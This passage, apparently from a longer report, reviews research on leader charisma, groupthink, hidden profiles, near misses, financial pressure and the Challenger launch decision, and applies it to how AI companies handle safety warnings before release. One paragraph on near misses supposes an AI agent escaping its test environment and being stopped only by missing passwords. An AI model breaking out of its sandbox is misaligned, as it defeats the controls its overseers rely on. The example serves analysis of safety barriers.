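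Schjoedt and colleagues (2011), in *The Power of Charisma*, looked for reduced scrutiny in the brain by playing recorded prayers to Christians who believed in healing by prayer and to non-believers. Each group had 20 people, according to Hot Air's *How charisma works* (2010), which reposts a news summary. The researchers told participants that a non-Christian had read six of the prayers, an ordinary Christian another six, and a healer the last six, but ordinary Christians had read them all.

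Only the believers' brain activity depended on who they thought was speaking. When they thought it was the healer, activity fell in parts of the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, regions that contribute to vigilance and to judging what people say. It fell less when they thought the speaker was an ordinary Christian. Believers whose activity fell more tended to rate the speaker as more charismatic afterwards.

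The design is strong because the researchers assigned the reputations themselves, so better delivery could not explain the healer's supposed gifts. The result also fits the idea that charisma works on people who share the leader's values. But brain activity is weaker evidence about the listeners' judgment. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, describes the result as a "suspension of critical evaluation", but those regions take part in many kinds of thinking, and activity might fall because listening to a trusted voice is easier. A prayer also makes no claim that the listener could check, so a better test would have had the healer say something wrong.

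### Leaders who feel powerful

A leader can also prevent a warning without persuading anyone, by talking so much that nobody gets to raise it. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments on this. In each, the researchers made some leaders feel powerful by having them write about a time when they had power over someone, and used a task that required people to share what they knew.

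The first experiment used 106 students in 20 teams, who played a simulation of climbing Mount Everest that took about 80 minutes. Team members estimated that leaders who felt powerful did 33% of the talking and other leaders 19%. They also rated the leaders who felt powerful as less open to ideas. Teams with these leaders met 59% of their goals, and the other teams met 76%.

In the second, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Eight of the clues went to only one member each, and a team was unlikely to identify the culprit unless members shared them. One member of each team had written beforehand about either power or grocery shopping, and in half the teams that person wore a name tag marked "LEADER". Of the teams with a tagged leader, 3 of 12 found the culprit when the leader had written about power, and 9 of 12 did when the leader had written about grocery shopping. Without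 the tag, somewhat over half the teams succeeded with either topic. People who had written about power behaved slightly more autocratically with or without the tag, but they got much more of the talking time only if they wore it. The other members therefore seem to have played a part, by giving way to a person with a title.

In the third experiment, 38 teams of four had to choose a chief financial officer. The best candidate looked weak if members considered only the information they all had. None of the nine teams whose leader felt powerful chose that candidate, compared with five of nine teams with other leaders. The difference mostly disappeared when the leader's instructions included a reminder that every member had something unique to contribute.

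Effects so large from a few sentences of writing are a reason for suspicion. The samples are small. If two of the nine successful teams in the murder mystery had named the wrong suspect, the difference would not have been statistically significant on the paper's test. In the Everest experiment, the leaders who were made to feel powerful also wrote about how their experience of power could inform their strategy for the next day, while the comparison leaders wrote nothing. Some of the leaders who did this writing may have talked more because they took it as advice.

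There is also a question about the data in the paper on powerful leaders, which Francesca Gino co-wrote. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, as reported in GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The university's investigation had concluded that she committed research misconduct in four papers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades*. Byrne (2025), in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, quotes her denial. The paper on powerful leaders is not one of the four. However, Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, lists her as handling the data for all three of its experiments. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with them, but they deserve little weight until an independent team repeats them.

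### Directive leaders and close groups

Older experiments on groupthink support a more modest version of the same claim, and they don't depend on Gino's data. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers had student teams discuss a personnel crisis at a school. She trained some leaders to announce their preferred solution at the start and push for it, and others to invite discussion and hold back their own view. To test the effect of cohesion, she also made some teams out of friends and others out of strangers.

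Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Cohesion made no reliable difference, and the combination Janis worried about most, a pushy leader with a close group, was not especially harmful.

Carrie Leana found much the same in *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (1985), an experiment with 208 students in groups of four. Groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer alternatives. But members of the less cohesive groups kept more information to themselves, the opposite of what Janis' model predicts. This may be because people find it easier to disagree with friends than with strangers. The finding also fits research in which people hold back when they expect embarrassment or punishment.

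Esser's review also covered these and other laboratory tests. They supported the effect of directive leadership fairly well but not the effect of cohesion, partly because cohesion can mean different things. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled the available tests in 1994 and found that cohesion based on members liking one another tended to go with worse decisions, while cohesion based on commitment to the task tended to go with better ones. The tests therefore mainly support Janis's claim about leaders who promote a solution early.

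The experimental evidence suggests that a tight-knit staff with a shared mission, which critics of AI companies often cite as a sign of groupthink, is a poor indicator of it. A better indicator is a chief executive who opens a release meeting by saying that the model should ship on Thursday.

Still, directive leaders don't always suppress information. In a 1998 study, James Larson and colleagues found that groups with participative leaders brought up more information overall. But directive leaders were more likely to repeat information once someone had mentioned it, especially information that only one member had held. If someone raises a warning and a forceful leader takes it seriously, the leader may therefore repeat it and get it more attention than an easygoing leader would.

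### Hidden profiles

Groups often fail to mention such facts even without a forceful leader. Psychologists study this with hidden profile tasks, like the murder mystery above, in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

Suppose three people are reviewing a release, and all of them know the same three reasons to go ahead. There are also six equally good reasons to wait, but each reviewer knows just two of them, and no two reviewers know the same ones. Each reviewer therefore favours release, by three reasons to two. If they pooled what they knew, they would find six reasons to wait and three to release.

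Discussion doesn't reliably correct this, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances of coming up. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the task in 1985, described the effect with a simple formula. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability m, and n members know it, then

probability that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m at 40%, a reason that all three reviewers know comes up 78% of the time, and a reason that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. On average, the group will hear about 2.4 reasons to release and 2.4 reasons to wait, so evidence that favours waiting by two to one sounds evenly balanced. If a talkative leader halves m to 20%, the group will hear about 1.5 reasons to release and 1.2 reasons to wait. The discussion then favours release, even though no one in the example is loyal, greedy or afraid.

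The evidence for hidden profiles is much stronger than for anything else in research on groups and warnings. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared information made better decisions. It made no clear difference whether they talked face to face or through computers.

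The experiments show that an ordinary discussion is a poor way to find a danger that is visible only by combining several people's knowledge. The eightfold gap should not be read as an estimate of how often real committees go wrong, because experimenters design these tasks so that the shared information misleads. In a real release review, the shared information will often support the right decision.

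AI evaluations can easily produce this situation. One tester may know that the model did unusually well on a biology exercise, another that it did so with weak prompts, and a third that the same prompts had hidden an ability in an earlier model. Each finding looks minor alone. This is a small version of Vaughan's structural secrecy, involving only three people in a room. A company with hundreds of testers, separate teams and short summaries for executives has many more ways to miss the connection. But a company can circulate written results before the meeting, which groups in laboratory experiments usually can't do.

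### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people learn from lucky escapes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They described a project manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure he skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw and went without a review by outside colleagues. Participants, who included business students, NASA employees and space-industry contractors, read one of three endings:

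- The spacecraft worked without any trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but because of the way the sun happened to line up with the spacecraft, it could still send data.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun lined up badly, and the spacecraft was lost.

They then rated the manager's decisions and ability about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much less favourably after the loss.

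This grouping is a mistake. The last two managers made the same choices, and the same flaw turned out to be real. Their outcomes differed only because of the sun's position, which neither manager controlled. If participants had judged the decision, they would have rated those two managers about the same. The trouble-free manager arguably deserves a somewhat better rating, since nothing in his mission showed that the flaw was serious.

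In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive on through bad weather or wait. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone was given the same probability of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the danger feel smaller without giving people a reason to revise the odds.

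A near miss can sometimes be reasonable grounds for comfort, and it is possible to calculate when. Suppose a spacecraft design has a 10% probability of being flawed. Sound designs malfunction on 2% of flights and flawed ones on 20%. After a malfunction, the spacecraft survives by luck half the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| What the observer learns about one flight | How the odds of a flaw change | New probability of a flaw |
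|---|---|---|
| Nothing malfunctioned | × 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82 | 8% |
| The spacecraft survived, with no further detail | × 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91 | 9% |
| The spacecraft malfunctioned and luck saved it | × 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 | 53% |

The last two rows can describe the same flight. An observer who hears only that the spacecraft survived should feel slightly reassured, but one who also knows how it survived should be alarmed. A company's reporting system therefore strongly affects what the company learns, because summarizing such a flight as "no harm occurred" turns strong evidence of danger into weak evidence of safety.

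It is reasonable to be reassured by a near miss when it tested a protection whose strength was in doubt. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment but can't do any damage because it has no passwords. If engineers already knew that agents sometimes get out, and had withheld the passwords as a second barrier, the incident is some evidence that the second barrier works. But one success is limited evidence. If the engineers had thought it equally likely that the barrier holds 95% of the time or 50% of the time, one success would raise the probability of the 95% figure from 50% to about 66%. If the passwords were missing because someone forgot to install them, the incident is no evidence that the company's protections work, and the company has also learned that its agents can get out.

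Whether people misread a near miss seems to depend on which feature of it they notice. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin followed up the earlier work by studying decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a past escape as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern appeared in groups with different amounts of real experience of the hazards.

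These results are fairly good evidence for one step in Vaughan's account, in which a flaw that has done no harm comes to look acceptable. They are also evidence that this step isn't inevitable. But most participants made a single choice or rated a single decision, so the experiments don't reproduce the gradual drift that distinguishes her theory.

### The distance to a release decision

Most of these studies last between a few minutes and a couple of hours. Their participants are usually students who have just met and can lose at most a small bonus. An employee of an AI company may have followed the same leader for five years, have most of their wealth in the company's shares, and believe that the work will affect everyone alive. These conditions could make deference much stronger than in any laboratory study. But the employee may also be an expert who has days to examine the result, colleagues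 to consult and a written threshold to cite, any of which could make deference weaker. The laboratory effect sizes are therefore not reliable estimates of the effect in an AI company, where it could be larger or smaller.

The outcomes these experiments measure are a bigger problem. Researchers have measured the number of envelopes filled, facial expressions, brain activity, the number of options discussed, and ratings of a fictional manager. Very few have given someone a warning and followed it to a decision. The strongest evidence is therefore about whether information comes up in a meeting, and the weakest is about what a decision-maker does after hearing it.

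An AI company could run a more useful experiment on its own staff by giving experienced testers the same ambiguous evaluation result and telling a randomly chosen half that the chief executive had already looked at it and was not worried. Each tester would then estimate the probability of serious harm and recommend whether to release. If the chief executive's opinion moved the estimates by more than the chief executive's record of past judgments justified, that would be direct evidence of deference. Also randomly varying the cost of delay would show whether commercial pressure affects the estimate or only the recommendation. The main difficulty is that the testers would have to believe the result was real, and the company would have to be willing to publish what it found.

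## Statistical studies of leadership, incentives and safety

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot assign leaders to companies or set chief executives' pay, so they compare companies as they are. These studies cover real employees and real accidents, but companies with different leaders usually differ in other ways too. The research on leadership and workplace safety mostly contradicts the idea that inspiring leaders are dangerous.

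### Inspiring managers

Clarke (2013), in *Safety leadership*, pooled earlier studies of transformational leadership, which is broader than charisma, and of active transactional leadership, in which managers set expectations, watch for mistakes and correct them. Both styles were associated with safer behaviour. Transformational leadership was mainly associated with participation, meaning voluntary efforts such as raising concerns, while active transactional leadership was important for compliance with rules. Leaders seemed to have much of their effect by shaping safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much safety matters relative to other goals. Clarke concluded that combining the two styles is best.

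If this carries over to AI companies, employees should raise more warnings under an inspiring chief executive than under a dull one. But a safety framework also depends on people obeying its thresholds when that is inconvenient, which is closer to compliance.

The size of such correlations is hard to trust, because much of this research asks the same employees to rate both their manager and the safety of their workplace. Someone who likes their job will tend to give both good marks. If a share s of the variation in each score comes from this general mood, then

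observed correlation = (1 − s) × true correlation + s

With s at 30%, two unrelated variables would show a correlation of 0.30, and a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.44. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since an accident can lower people's opinion of their manager.

Injury records are a partial check on safety climate ratings. Beus and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, cite earlier meta-analyses in which workplaces with better safety climates had fewer injuries, so the ratings probably reflect more than mood. But they also cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. A workplace can therefore have few recorded injuries because people are afraid to report them.

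Surveys can also mislead if unhappy people leave. *How is safety climate formed?* (He and colleagues, 2019) explains safety climate partly by who joins an organisation, whom it selects and who stays. By the same logic, an AI company whose doubters resign could get a better score the following year, because the people who would have rated it badly are gone.

*The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (Vergauwe, Wille and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest evidence on very high charisma itself. Its three studies covered about 800 business leaders and 7,500 of their superiors, peers and subordinates, according to Harvard Business Review's *Too much charisma can make leaders look less effective* (2017). The leaders took a personality test, and the people around them rated their effectiveness. Because the two measurements came from different people, a rater's mood could not inflate the link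 between them.

Ratings of leaders' effectiveness rose with charisma up to a moderate level and then fell. The decline began at a higher level of charisma among emotionally stable leaders. Leaders with little charisma did too little strategic work, such as setting a direction, while very charismatic ones neglected the day-to-day operational work of carrying out a plan.

Safety testing is mostly operational work, so a very charismatic leader could plausibly do harm in this way even if nobody defers to them. A chief executive who finds evaluations boring may not read the results. But the raters judged general effectiveness, not safety, and a chief executive's neglect might do little damage if a competent deputy runs the testing.

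### Stock options

Research on financial incentives gives the critics more support. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) examines chief executives' stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. According to the university's announcement of the study (Gilroy, 2015), boards grant options because executives are thought to be too cautious with risky projects that could lose them their jobs.

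Options can overcorrect for this. An executive might have options to buy shares at $100, the current price. A cautious decision would leave the price at $100, while a reckless one would be equally likely to raise it to $130 or lower it to $50. The reckless decision is bad for shareholders, since the price would average $90. But the executive's options would be worth $30 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $15, compared with nothing after the cautious decision.

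Wowak and colleagues studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates, all with sales and assets of at least $10 million, according to Public Citizen. They measured stock options as a share of the chief executive's pay over two years and counted product recalls in the following year. Companies where options made up a larger share of that pay were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls.

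The pay was set the year before the recalls, so the recalls cannot have determined it, which strengthens the case for causation. But a third factor could still explain both. For example, a company launching many new products may be more likely to pay in options and also more likely to have recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company issues one after somebody has noticed a problem and acted on it. A company that ignored every complaint might have fewer recalls than a careful competitor.

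Wowak and colleagues found a weaker link between options and recalls when the chief executive was a founder or had served for a long time. This is relevant to AI, where founders lead most of the best-known companies. The weaker link suggests that option pay changes founders' behaviour less, perhaps because they already have so much invested in the company. It doesn't show that founders have fewer safety problems, because the link would also be weak if founders were equally reckless with or without options.

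### Forecasts, analysts and the stock market

Investors can put pressure on all of a company's managers at once. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's profits, and its share price can drop if profits fall just short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether the effort to avoid this makes work less safe for employees. They matched injury records from individual US shops and factories with their owners' profits. According to the researchers' own summary, which Metroforensics (2017) reposted, the sample covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 and had 35,350 observations, each for one workplace in one year.

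Companies that met or just beat the forecast had injury rates 5–15% higher than those that missed it or beat it comfortably, after adjustment for other factors. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at the companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others.

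Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers reached the target by making people work harder and by cutting spending, including spending on safety. They found that the extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary expenses. Companies that beat the forecast comfortably did not have even more injuries, which is evidence against the rival explanation that a late rush of orders both tired the workers and lifted profits to the target. Some companies that missed the forecast presumably also overworked people or cut safety spending, which would make the measured difference too small.

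This is the best statistical evidence that production pressure reduces safety in ordinary companies, but the effect is modest, and most of the injuries would have happened without that pressure.

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found that US listed companies had fewer injuries than comparable private ones, although listing on a stock market exposes a company to these forecasts and so might be expected to make work more dangerous overall. Before any adjustment, the gap was about 8% relative to hours worked (a rate of 8.4 against 9.1), according to the study's online appendix, and about 6% for injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer.

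Under-reporting could produce a gap of that size. If private companies recorded 50% of their injuries and listed companies recorded 46%, their true injury rates would be the same. So the case for a real effect depends on the evidence about why listed companies would be safer.

Liang and colleagues argue that listed companies are under closer scrutiny than private ones. The media report more on their safety problems, and regulators make more unscheduled inspections and impose larger fines. In the most convincing test, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones after a local newspaper closed. A factory's safety record rarely causes a newspaper to close, so a closure is close to an experiment that removes some of the scrutiny. A weak local economy could harm both the newspaper and the factory, but it should then harm private factories as well.

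Analysts seem to both improve and worsen safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. Those companies invested more in safety and more often put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, because attention from analysts may make a company safer in most years, while a forecast that is only just within reach may make it more dangerous in a particular year. Qi, in *Building a safer future?*, similarly describes public attention as a "double-edged sword".

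This research therefore does not justify predicting that Anthropic's listing will make it less safe. But scrutiny of factories works because outsiders can find out when a worker is injured. If an AI company explains away a worrying test result, there is no injury to report, and journalists may never hear of it. Investors still see the company's revenue every quarter. A listed AI company could therefore face most of the financial pressure of a listing with much less of the protection that outside scrutiny provides, unless it has to publish its test results and incidents.

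### Cockpit recordings

None of these studies shows what happened to a particular warning. The best statistical evidence on that probably comes from aircraft cockpits. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed transcripts of cockpit and radio conversations from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, containing 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked every remark that raised a danger, then graded the response in the next three remarks: −1 if colleagues disagreed or reacted badly, 0 if they ignored the warning, 1 if they agreed and 2 if they acted at once.

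The crew raised a danger in 170 of the 172 accidents (99%). One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed in flight. Colleagues listened less consistently, responding well every time in 82 accidents (48%) and repeatedly responding badly in 33 (19%). Noort and colleagues don't say what percentage of warnings were heeded, but across 1,090 responses the typical grade was slightly below verbal agreement.

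The 99% is the share of crews that raised at least one concern, so it can be high even if people kept many concerns to themselves. Noort's doctoral thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020), contrasts it with earlier research in which people raised only about 44% of their concerns, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A crew with eight separate concerns and a 44% chance of raising each would still raise at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.56⁸). People also have every reason to speak once a crash is close, when it may be too late. On one US Air Force flight, the co-pilot pointed out a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but they had no time to avoid them. Earlier silence could therefore still have contributed to many of these accidents.

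Cockpit recordings show that speaking up is often not enough. On Kalitta 808, a cargo flight that stalled and crashed in 1993, the flight engineer warned twice that the plane was too slow. The others were busy looking for a strobe light on the ground and did not respond. Everyone in the cockpit was at risk, so nobody was protecting revenue at someone else's expense. If people can ignore a warning when their own lives depend on it, then an ignored warning at an AI company is weak evidence of greed or of devotion to a founder, because the decision-maker may have been concentrating on another problem.

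Authority affected who spoke up. Noort and colleagues used an index, running from about 0 to 100, of how readily people in a country accept unequal power. A rise of 50 points reduced the odds of a junior crew member raising a danger by about a third. Captains in more hierarchical countries were not noticeably worse at listening. Crews responded less well to warnings from juniors than from captains, but in the thesis version the speaker's rank explained less than half a percent of the variation in responses. The journal version gives a much larger share, but its test statistic doesn't match its reported p-value, so the smaller figure seems safer to use.

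Crews raised fewer dangers overall when colleagues responded badly. This link was weak, explaining about 4% of the variation between accidents, and raising fewer dangers could partly have caused the bad responses. Still, it is a reason for caution when nobody raises concerns at a release meeting, because people may have raised the same worry earlier without effect.

A sample of accidents leaves out every flight on which the captain listened and the plane landed safely. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, partly fixed this by studying 45 incidents, a third of which ended with no deaths or damage. Listeners rarely dismissed a concern openly. More often they glossed over it, or agreed with it and then didn't act, which the researchers call token listening. The researchers also point out that a good listener sometimes has to refuse a mistaken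 request. The earlier grading scale counted every disagreement as bad listening, so the 33 bad cases may include warnings that colleagues were right to reject.

One of the near misses shows that a prompt, polite answer can leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where other planes were waiting. They told the controller that they could see lights on the runway and asked whether they were cleared to land. The controller misunderstood the problem and answered, correctly, that the runway was empty, so the crew carried on. Neither the crew nor the controller recognized the mistake until a pilot on the taxiway asked over the radio where the plane was going. The controller then told the crew to abort.

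In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) later extended the work to 412 incidents and found that better listening helped crews regain an accurate understanding of the situation, which made the outcome less severe. This is better evidence that listening prevents harm than a study of accidents alone could provide, although crews with easier problems may also find it easier to listen.

### Fewer accidents, larger harms

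An AI company's worst accident might kill thousands of people but might never happen, so Caskey and Ozel's study would be nearly impossible to repeat with catastrophes in place of injuries. Researchers would need to observe more than 2,000 accidents to reliably detect a 12.5% difference in their rate, and about 70 even if commercial pressure doubled the risk. (Both figures assume two groups of equal size, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.) The lack of a statistical link between commercial pressure and AI disasters is therefore no evidence that pressure is harmless.

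Researchers could count something more common, such as the days between finishing a model and releasing it, the evaluations the company skipped, or the incidents it reported. Several AI developers now belong to listed companies, so researchers could also compare releases made just before a financial deadline with other releases. Shorter testing before deadlines would be a warning sign but would not show that the models were more dangerous, because a company may have good reason to test a minor update only briefly. Incident counts have the same problem as recalls, since a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents.

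Workplace injuries may also be a poor guide to AI accidents. Employers pay for some of the injuries they cause, through compensation, fines and lost work, and injured workers can complain. Most victims of an AI accident would be outsiders, and the harm could far exceed what the company is worth. These differences suggest that commercial pressure could have a larger effect on safety at AI companies than Caskey and Ozel found in their study. But the effect could also be smaller, because AI companies employ people specifically to look for catastrophic risks, while a factory manager who cuts the training budget may not think of it as a safety decision.

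The research on options applies least directly to ordinary staff, many of whom hold shares. Wowak and colleagues did not test shares with restrictions on sale in *Throwing caution to the wind*, but the study prompted a suggestion, reported in *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (2015), that such shares balance risks better because the holder loses money when a gamble fails. However, the holder's losses reflect harm to the company much more than harm to everyone else.

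An employee with $5 million in shares, for example, loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the price by 2%. If the feared accident would make the shares worthless, the delay protects the employee's wealth on average only when the probability of the accident is above 2%, however many people it would kill. Someone who can sell before the harm becomes apparent has even less financial reason to wait, which is an argument for making senior staff hold their shares for years. Many of these employees care about more than money, and some joined because they were worried about AI, but the financial incentive their shares give them to be cautious is limited by the value of the company.

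## NASA's accident inquiries

Catastrophes are too rare for most statistical methods, so much of what researchers know about rejected warnings comes from official inquiries, which can demand internal memos and question the people who made the decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, did both in 1986. Most later arguments about *Challenger* concern how to interpret the evidence it collected.

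### The O-rings before *Challenger*

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments that workers stacked at the launch site. Each joint between segments, called a field joint, had two O-rings, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But a pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load, though the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed, and the Commission found no reply to either.

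Later tests and flights confirmed the problem in stages:

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | Stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
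| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and flew because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, after the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the rocket's nozzle, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the backup eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

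Erosion on the April 1985 flight was nearly twice the supposed maximum, which should have cast serious doubt on the calculation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that the calculation only applied if the first ring sealed, and that a weak leak test had let a bad seal through. NASA raised the test pressure and kept flying, but engineers knew that a stronger test could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 88% at the highest.

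In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the struggling repair effort with the word "HELP!" In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close its old problem reports, and Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, listed 17 reasons for closing the one on the joints, although the repair was unfinished. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff then marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error and that it kept the constraint from coming up in the readiness review for *Challenger*.

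### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their data by teleconference to Marshall staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended not launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

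George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

Thiokol's discussion off the line lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of soot that had got past the seals, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. According to Boisjoly, no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. When Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended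 a launch, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call.

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which was impossible. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six field joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Far less than proof would have justified waiting, because if each joint had a one in six chance of failing, at least one would fail on about two launches in three.

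The two sides also seem to have had different delays in mind. Earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, while Mulloy was thinking about how a permanent 53°F rule would affect winter launches. In the stopping rule, C is far smaller for a delay of a few hours than for one lasting until April.

Thiokol's engineers could have made a much stronger case from the company's own data. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commissioners also included the flights without damage. Field joints were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among those with damage would be less than half a percent.

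The cold flights all came after NASA had raised the pressure of the field joints' leak test, which complicates the comparison. But among the 15 flights with the stronger test, field joints had problems on all four cold launches and only two of the eleven warmer ones. That pattern would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The officials with final authority over the launch did not hear about the dispute. Shortly after the teleconference, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to tell him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He later testified that the launch broke no rule and that Marshall could therefore settle the matter itself.

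The commissioners concluded that Marshall tended to keep serious problems in-house instead of reporting them upwards, and that Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". They also described "unrelenting pressure" for more flights while NASA was cutting its safety programmes, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

### Misconduct, mistake or groupthink

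In Vaughan's rival account, the managers followed the rules and believed that the launch was safe. She based it on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and on transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified in public. In an interview in Davies's *Risk in the rules* (1996), she said that working engineers were under-represented at the hearings. She also said that much of what looked suspicious afterwards was normal in aerospace engineering, because no ground test could reproduce all the forces of a flight.

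On this reading, Marshall's managers challenged a contractor's data as they usually did, and Thiokol's case did not meet the usual standard because Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Hardy's testimony supports this, since he described the discussion as typical. He had also promised to respect a refusal, which a manager determined to launch at any cost would be unlikely to do.

Other testimony fits Vaughan's account less well. Lund said that he had never heard such things from Marshall before, which suggests that the standard changed that night. The Commission also found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to Aldrich's level, although NASA's procedures required it to. Vaughan is probably right that the managers sincerely thought the seals would hold, but her claim that they followed the rules seems too strong.

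Mason's testimony shows how someone can be both sincere and under pressure. He said that Thiokol's managers took comfort from a test in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint. But the engineers mainly worried that a ring stiff with cold would not move into place in time, which the test did not address. People who want to launch may overrate such an argument without realizing it.

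The commissioners also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring erosion as an unavoidable risk, which is close to Vaughan's own theory. They and Vaughan disagree mainly about the night before the launch.

Before Vaughan's book came out in 1996, groupthink was the dominant explanation for the Challenger disaster, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. In *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tried to test it by coding statements in the Commission's report as evidence for or against each part of Janis's model. Esser later wrote that statements fitting the model were twice as common as statements contradicting it, and that the ratio rose in the last 24 hours before the launch.

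The commissioners wrote their report to explain a failure, so they had more reason to describe suppressed doubts than careful discussion. Nobody can tell whether two to one is a high ratio without coding a review that ended well in the same way. Researchers also disagreed about how many of the eight symptoms of groupthink were present in the *Challenger* decision. In 1991 one team found all eight, but in 1995 Esser found only five. Groupthink doesn't fit well with the open objections or with participants working for different organisations in different states, though it fits better with the silence at the end of the teleconference.

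### What 24 safe flights could show

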